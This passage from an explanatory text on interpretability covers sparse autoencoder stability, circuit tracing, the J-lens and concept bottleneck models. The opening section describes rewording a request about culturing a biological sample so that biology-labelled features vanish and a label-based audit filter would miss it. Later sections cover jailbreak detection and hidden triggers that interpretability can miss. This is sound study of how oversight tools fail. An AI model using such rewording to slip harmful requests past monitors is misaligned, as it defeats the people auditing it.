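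They measured the change with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. One example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", with "somebody" as a synonym for "someone". At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2's autoencoder had biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. The optimiser targeted these four and found a state in the box where none of them was in the top eight. Three of the original eight remained, with labels for copyright, cultural practices and data structures. The two lists together contain 8 + 8 − 3 = 13 different features, so the index is 3/13, or 0.23. An auditor who relied on the biological labels to block dangerous requests would have let this one through. But the original list was hardly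 clear either, since it already included the features for copyright and data structures.

The main results use the 20 most active features. These are the averages over all layers:

| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
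| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.78 means that between 17 and 18 of the 20 features survive, and 0.13 means that fewer than five do. Ladner and Althoff report reductions of 73 and 95 per cent in their text, which come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the least stable stand-in in the table. Gemma 2's autoencoder is much more stable, but every stand-in loses features as the rewording gets stronger, and a better attack could only lower the indices.

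Stability alone does not show whether a stand-in is accurate. An unstable stand-in may be correctly reflecting changes in what the model computes, and an autoencoder that always activated the same 20 harmless-looking features would score a perfect 1 for stability whatever the model did.

### How far apart the two networks can be

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the stand-in's output matches the original's. They call a stand-in *δ-equivalent* to its part of the model if, for every state h in the box,

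‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or
‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference between corresponding numbers. If the state is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the copy is (1.8, −0.9, 1.0), the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. The stand-in is faithful if a small δ is enough for the whole box.

The states in the box can't all be tested, so the smallest possible δ has to be estimated with a lower and an upper bound. An optimiser searches for a state where the difference between the two networks is large, and the difference it finds is a lower bound. For the upper bound, a verification program processes the entire box through both networks at once and calculates limits that the difference cannot exceed. These limits are guaranteed to hold but are looser than necessary, because the program has to overestimate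 the range of possible values at each nonlinear step.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the program certified a δ below 1 on average. Even this is not negligible, because rewording a sentence can change numbers in the model's own stream by as much. The gap grows in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think it arguably becomes too large for meaningful interpretation. The lower bound rises along with the upper one, so the program's overestimation cannot fully explain the growth. They saw the same trend in the other models. But δ is not adjusted for the size of the numbers in the stream, which typically grows from layer to layer in a transformer, so part of the trend may simply reflect those larger numbers.

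Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the range of differences possible within each box cut the certified bound by about 90 per cent, but the median bound was still about 50. The number of active features also fell, from about 74 to about 14, and the copy of the original sentences became slightly worse. In a separate test with boxes of radius 0.01, far smaller than the typical paraphrase box, the retraining made the median bound worse, raising it from 11 to 30.

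A closer match also didn't make the features much more stable. Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. They think it is reasonable to attribute this to GPT-2 itself, since its next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. If they are right, a perfect stand-in for GPT-2 would also be unstable, and an auditor who wanted stable readings would need a different model.

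### Different dictionaries for the same model

A stand-in can copy a model's states closely and still divide them up in a way that depends more on the researcher's choices than on the model. Researchers often call an autoencoder's list of features its dictionary. Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries of different sizes agree, as they should if each is a partial list of the model's true concepts.

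Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary misses information by inserting features from a larger one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the new feature duplicates it. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these fires on "make sure", and on passages where it was active, the error rose about twice as much with the smaller dictionary as with the larger one. So an auditor who finds no feature for a concept may have used too small a dictionary.

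A larger dictionary can create a different problem by combining concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, and uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours this, just as it favoured the single feature in the example with two numbers. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the patterns of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. Given only a description of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for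 guessing. But the splits are rough, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the patterns.

In the bank's network, a small dictionary might have separate features for the district and for high debt, and a larger one might merge them. If the merged feature got the label "high debt", an auditor searching the labels for the district would find nothing.

The features an autoencoder learns depend on chance as well as on its size. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, whose result Ladner and Althoff cite, found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. Two such sets of features could both be useful, but neither can be the one correct list of what the model has learned.

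Good labels don't prove that the stand-in matches the original either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models. One possible reason is that a random network still preserves information about which words it received. A feature can fire reliably on "Titanic" even if the network does nothing with that information. A high score is therefore evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it. The simulation test in the Goodfire paper is stronger in this respect because it measures damage to the model's predictions, and a random network's predictions are already useless.

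Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features the researchers knew in advance. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's states in ways that matter, but the method's poor performance where researchers could check the answer is discouraging.

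### Google DeepMind's change of course

In April 2024, the main goals of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Later that year, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. By March 2025, the team had made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

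Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should already help with some practical task. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They compared autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, using weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

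The linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features. On 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain, the probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. No single feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

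Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the state instead of the state itself. This made almost no difference on familiar kinds of prompt, but on unfamiliar ones the score fell by 0.048, so the probe would misrank about 50 pairs in 1,000 instead of one. The autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would not have revealed the loss.

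The team acknowledged that one task proves little, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple baselines did as well as autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as finding faults in a dataset. The researchers did not rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

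*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets out the team's new approach. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, measuring progress by how small an error they achieved at a given sparsity. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered unless it reached zero. The team now starts from a task with a measurable result that bears on safety and tries simple methods first. It still sees complete reverse engineering of a network as far out of reach, but does not claim that others should stop trying. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and Google DeepMind's summary calls on more researchers to join.

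### A source of hypotheses

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the harmful-intent test shows. He argues that even an autoencoder that split a model's states perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. Smith and colleagues partly agree, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case a perfect autoencoder would have failed too. The comparison also favours the probe because someone has to know what to look for and collect labelled examples before training one. An autoencoder can be trained without either, so it can find things that nobody thought to look for.

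In DeepMind's experiment, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to be a feature for question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a classifier could have done well by spotting questions. The team removed this difference and others like it before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. The autoencoder did not have to be faithful for this to work, because the team could confirm the fault by reading the prompts. The researchers doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the text that most strongly activated a probe.

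Marks sees more value in cases where people know about a problem but have no data that would isolate it. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Without using any examples labelled for gender, they identified the features that seemed to concern it and switched them off. An auditor at the bank who can't separate district from debt using its records could do the same with the features that seem to represent district. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

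To test a hypothesis that a stand-in suggests about the original model, researchers need to change the relevant units in the original. If the output changes as predicted, they have evidence about the original, even if the stand-in was crude.

That works for something the stand-in has picked up. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a faithful replacement network may have too few features to represent an unsafe one, so nobody forms the hypothesis. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people cope, provided other methods fill the gaps. That could still miss almost one in five uses of a concept, possibly including a hidden trigger.

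## Can people follow how concepts combine into an answer?

Suppose every label in the bank's network is right, and one neuron fires for the applicant's district and another for high debt. Both fire when the network refuses her. The labels don't show whether one neuron or both caused the refusal, because that depends on how later units use the two signals. Researchers try to settle such questions by finding a *circuit*, a set of units and connections that carries out one piece of a model's computation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the aim in *circuit-tracer* as finding the features that caused an output and joining them into a graph that explains how each feature and the output arose.

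### From an answer back to its causes

Circuit tracing starts with one prompt and one output. The output is usually the model's score for its next token, or the total score of its few likeliest tokens. The researcher then works backwards and calculates how much each unit contributed to that score. Arora and colleagues, from the research group Transluce and Stanford University, do this for neurons:

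contribution = a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, m is the score, and ∂m/∂a is how fast the score rises as the activation rises. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the score is 10. If a neuron for Texas has an activation of 3, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the neuron contributes 1.5, or 15 per cent of the score. The same calculation links neurons to each other. If a neuron for Dallas accounts for 2.4 of the Texas neuron's activation of 3, it contributes 80 per cent of the 1.5, or 1.2. An *attribution graph* shows this as an arrow from Dallas to Texas with a weight of 1.2.

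Contributions add up like this only in a model that just multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, and real models do more than that. The method therefore freezes some steps at the values they took on this prompt. For a gated neuron with a gate sum of 3, SiLU(3) is 2.86, which the method treats as 3 times a constant 0.95. Where the neuron multiplies two sums, the method gives each sum half the credit, since otherwise both would get credit for the whole product. The method also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much information moves to each token from the others. So the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the question, but not why an attention block moved it there. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, now has a tracer for a small Qwen model that adds this explanation.

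Next, the researcher prunes the graph. For the Dallas question, a cut-off of 0.5 per cent of the score left 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 of them by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. But the groups leave out the other 234 neurons, which had also passed the cut-off.

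The frozen model only approximates the real one, so researchers test the graph by intervening on the real model. They can ablate units or use *activation patching*, which copies some activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, they can copy activations from a prompt about Oakland into the run about Dallas and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their names suggested, but the "state" group did not change it. In most of the 50 questions they tried, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

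Multiplying a neuron's activation by −4 flips its sign and makes it four times as strong as normal, a value it may never reach in ordinary use. If the answer changes, that shows the neuron can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron did so on the original prompt.

Researchers can also test a circuit as a whole. They replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

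faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) the score with only the circuit running normally, and m(∅) the score with every unit at its average. Suppose that after "The parents" the model prefers "are" to "is" by 4.0 points, by 3.8 with the circuit alone, and by 0.2 with everything averaged. The faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or about 0.95. A second test, for *completeness*, averages out the circuit and leaves the rest running. If the preference survives, other units can do the same job. On four grammar tasks of this kind, about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests.

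### The spider and the ant

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to follow an answer that takes more than one step. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might have worked out the animal first or gone straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8".

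To find out, they built the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which lists the words that a state of the residual stream tends to make the model say, either at once or later on. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the state for token t in that layer and h_final,t′ is the final state for the same token or a later one. The derivative is a table of numbers showing how a small change in the earlier state alters the final one. They averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts, so that J_ℓ reflects the model's general tendencies and not the peculiarities of one prompt. To read a state h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step:

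lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, compares this to interrupting the model mid-thought. The logit lens works well in late layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones, where the J-lens can still find readable words. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens also gives mostly noise.

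In the middle layers the J-lens showed "spider". That is evidence that the model represented the animal, but not that the answer depended on it. The researchers therefore swapped the spider for an ant. Each word has its own pattern of numbers in each layer, its J-lens vector. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors a state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else in the state alone:

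c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two vectors, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the best-fitting amounts when the vectors overlap. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) for "ant", the state (5, 1, 7) would contain 5 of spider and 1 of ant, and the swap would turn it into (1, 5, 7). When the researchers swapped the amounts of spider and ant at every token, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

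This is better evidence than an ablation would have been, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "8", but few would make it give the number of legs on the animal that the researchers had put in. Across the prompts they tested, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer. This counts against the explanation that the "spider" vector already contains some of the "8" vector, so that swapping the animals also puts in a "6". If that were why the swap worked, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

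The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions and drew each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54 per cent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent. So the swap failed on about 15 of the 50 questions even in the larger models. In those cases the model may have found the answer another way, or it may have represented the concept in a form that the word's vector doesn't capture. The J-lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own.

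A swap can also test whether different parts of the model use the same representation. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. They tried 192 such swaps, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer came first in 76 of them, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

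### Present but unused, used but absent

An auditor who sees a concept in a model can't assume that the model's answer depends on it. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever task the researchers gave the model. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

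The model can also use information that the J-lens does not show. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But the J-lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

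An auditor who applied a J-lens to the bank's model could therefore see "district" in a case where it had no effect on the refusal, or miss it in a case where it caused the refusal. Swapping one district's vector for another's would expose the first mistake but would not reliably expose the second, because the state may contain no district vector to swap.

The part of a state that the J-lens can describe never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance, but it affects the model's answers more than that share suggests. The researchers built representations of the hidden intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, then divided each into a part that the J-lens vectors could express and a remainder. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the expressible part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent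 when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the J-lens vectors. These questions all had a known intermediate step with a one-word name, so the results don't show that everything an auditor might worry about passes through the same small part.

### How much of a graph can a person read?

The J-lens gives a list of words for each state, whereas an attribution graph is meant to show how the parts connect. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, introduced a version whose nodes are features of a replacement network, which uses transcoders in place of the model's MLPs. That year, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to one of the company's Claude models and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published came from the successes, so a reader who knows only those examples will overestimate how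 often tracing works.

One obstacle is that the replacement network does not copy the model completely. The graph corrects for the difference with *error nodes*, which have no labels, and tracing stops at them. If error nodes carried a third of the score for the bank's refusal, the auditor could not tell what that third was based on, and it might include the district. Graphs made of the model's own neurons have no error nodes, which is one reason Arora and colleagues prefer them.

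Another problem is the size of the graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, traced prompts in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model. Heavy pruning left 40 to 80 features per graph, and lighter pruning left about 585. Anthropic's researchers had reported that a person needs one to two hours to annotate a graph in full, including working out what the nodes have in common and grouping similar ones. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and 2,000 hours is roughly a working year. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

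Patel and colleagues therefore gave the work to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It describes each feature from five passages that activate it and from the words that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, another language model tried to recognise each group's members from a description, and GPT-5 mini's groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better. This test measures whether the contents of a group belong together, but not whether the group did what its name suggests.

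They tested that separately on 100 two-step questions about capitals. The method found a group for the hidden intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. But researchers already knew the structure of these questions. On arithmetic, the machine's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method also sorts features by their descriptions alone and ignores the arrows in the graph, so a person still has to work out how the groups act on one another.

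*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the graph. For each neuron, the system records which words in the prompt drove it and which possible next words it promoted, then groups neurons with similar records. A language model describes each group, and each description is scored by how well another model can predict the records from it. On the capitals task, the system's descriptions of what drives a group scored about the same as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For what a group promotes, the system's descriptions scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. The system had an advantage, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score. The researchers also studied a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons behind that response and could change the model's behaviour by steering them.

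Such systems are useful for deciding where a person should look. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for people to read. The readers found two of them interesting. In one, the text read "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the next word from the model under study was "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and when the model kept writing it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". It seems to have represented the river before naming it. A person can check a finding like this with one more intervention. But nobody read the other 990 graphs, so any assurance that they contained nothing alarming would rest on the language model's judgement.

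### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a person who could read a whole graph might find that another graph explains the behaviour equally well. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 11. They found neurons that suppress the years before the starting year and promote those after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a second attempt to explain this behaviour in the same model, using a replacement network. Some of the network's features resembled the known neurons. Others promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, one worked only when that year was 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones.

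The procedure may partly explain the difference. Goodfire's researchers chose their features from a single prompt, while Hanna's group combined many. The replacement network was also imperfect, with 59 per cent token accuracy. More generally, OpenAI researchers write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a traced circuit may reflect the units the researchers chose as well as the model's true mechanism.

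Better tools would not necessarily remove the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can produce this result in more than one way, for example:

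(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

To learn which steps the network used, the researchers tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, by running it with the rest removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count everything above 0.3 as "true", but "A and B" if we count only values above 0.7. The researchers considered an interpretation valid if the operations assigned to connected neurons were consistent with each other. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

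They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This is a thorough form of activation patching. The search found 159 matches that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

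As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

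All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in real ones, though they think someone would have to demonstrate this. The standard for a circuit was also lenient. A circuit counted as perfect if it could do the job alone, even if other parts of the network were doing the same job at the same time. A completeness test would reject many such circuits. In the bank's case, an auditor who finds a debt circuit that can reproduce every refusal hasn't ruled out a district circuit running alongside it.

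The XOR result also limits what the spider swap can show. The swap is strong evidence that, on that prompt, later layers used the part of the state that the J-lens reads as "spider". It doesn't show how those layers got from "spider" to 8, whether another route would have led to the same answer, or whether the model uses the same steps when the question is worded differently. More interventions can narrow the possibilities. But in the XOR network, incompatible explanations passed every intervention in the test, so passing does not prove that an explanation is the only one that fits.

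Whether this matters depends on the claim. If two accounts make the same predictions for every input and every change that the auditor cares about, either is acceptable, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics to get the same results. Méloux and colleagues regard this position as defensible, provided researchers say what they want an explanation for. But if the claim is that the network used debt *and not* district, two accounts that disagree on that point can't both be acceptable. For such cases, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an account to cover all of a network's states or to give a causal justification for what it leaves out. They don't think choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since a rival account may be only one neuron larger.

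In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead test whether two models work in the same way without first describing what that way is. They make variants of one model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, so each variant should still work in the same way. They then check how often the original's internal states are closer to a variant's than to the second model's. If this happens only about half the time, the second model matches the original as well as its own variants do. The score is 1 when a variant is closer in exactly half of the comparisons and 0 when a variant is always closer. If a variant is closer in 14 out of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.6.

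Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and built 100 networks for each program. Networks that ran the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then compared GPT-2 with Pythia, another family of language models, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to complete these sentences. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

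If a large model works like a small one on some task, people could study the small one instead. Sun and Toneva's results suggest that on the John and Mary sentences, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could stand in for one with 2.8 billion. That would ease the problem of size, but it only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. The comparison can distinguish two mechanisms without identifying either, and for the language models it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. If many accounts fit the small model, applying one of them to the large model doesn't rule out the others.

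## Can a network be built so that people can read it?

If engineers build a system from parts whose meanings they already know, they do not have to search for the right interpretation of it afterward. Some early medical programs were built this way. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred rules that its makers wrote with specialists. Each rule had conditions, a conclusion and a number for how strongly the conditions supported it. To test a possible diagnosis, MYCIN looked for rules that led to that diagnosis, then checked whether their conditions held by using other rules or asking the doctor.

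A doctor who didn't see the point of a question MYCIN asked could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was working on and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again printed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. Typing HOW went down the chain and printed the rules behind a conclusion. Because the program had actually run those rules, the replay faithfully described the mechanism, which no one can guarantee for an attribution graph.

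MYCIN could show which rules it had used, but when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with those rules, he found that they left out the reasons their authors had for writing them. In "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" (1983), he discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A student who knows only the rule can't judge when a dangerous infection would justify breaking it. Another rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. Its author chose that order so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but to someone reading the rule, the age condition looked like medical evidence.

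### Named concepts, many paths

MYCIN's rules were at least short enough to read one at a time. In a network of weighted connections, many small influences act together, and naming every unit does not make their combined effect obvious. Suppose the bank builds a network by hand in which every unit is a named concept. The influence of one concept on another along a single path is the product of the weights on that path, and the total influence is the sum over all paths. These are the paths from "self-employed" to "approve":

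| Path runs through | Weights | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| high income | 0.8 × 0.9 | +0.72 |
| irregular income | 0.5 × −0.4 | −0.20 |
| irregular income, then missed payments | 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.6 | −0.15 |
| few payslips | 0.6 × −0.3 | −0.18 |
| business debts | 0.4 × −0.5 | −0.20 |
| short trading record | 0.5 × −0.4 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | | **−0.21** |

The five weak paths together outweigh the strongest one, so a clerk who follows only the strongest path will wrongly conclude that the bank favours the self-employed. The total stays below zero if the clerk leaves out any one of the weak paths, so no single weak path explains the result.

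Six paths fit in a table, but a network with five intermediate layers of ten concepts each, all connected from layer to layer, has 100,000 paths from one input to the output. A computer can add them up instantly, but the clerk can't tell from the sum why it is negative. If the units also turn negative sums into zero, like the three-input unit worked by hand earlier, a path counts only when every unit on it is active, so the table changes from one applicant to the next.

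A designer who wants a readable network can therefore restrict the concepts that a decision passes through, or the number of connections between units.

### Forcing a decision through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, restricted the concepts. One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The first half of their network, g, turns an x-ray x into scores for ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second half, f, sees only these ten scores and predicts the grade. Training needs x-rays for which people have recorded both the grade y and the ten features c. In one version, both halves learn together by making this sum small:

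L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the grade, and the second measures the errors in the ten features. λ sets the weight of the second term. In two other versions, the first half of the network learns the features without regard to the grade. The second half then learns to predict the grade, from the network's scores in one version and from the radiologists' values in the other.

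A radiologist who sees that the network has scored a blemish on the film as a bone spur can change that score, and the second half of the network recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's scores with the recorded values. Correcting two features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. No radiologist took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a busy radiologist would notice the mistake.

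Corrections don't always help. When λ was only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The second half had evidently learned to use the scores for information other than the concepts they were named after.

Researchers call this *leakage*. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They trained the first half of a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no fours or fives. They then trained the second half to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Neither concept applied to any image, so the concepts could not help and the network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

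The network could do this because scores vary by degree. Two digits might score 0.02 and 0.10 for "is a 4". Both scores mean "no", but they also reflect how much each digit looks like a 4, which differs between odd and even digits. The first half of the network was trained without the odd-or-even task, so training the halves separately does not prevent leakage.

In the bank's case, the auditor might see scores for "high debt" and "steady income" but none for the district. If applicants from one district tended to score 0.34 for high debt and similar applicants from elsewhere 0.31, the second half of the network could still use that difference to infer the district. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial example in which the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the network had named scores for only two. It made almost no errors, which would have been impossible using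 only the true values of those two facts. Judging each concept's importance from the second half would also have been misleading, because one of the two appeared to matter more than it did.

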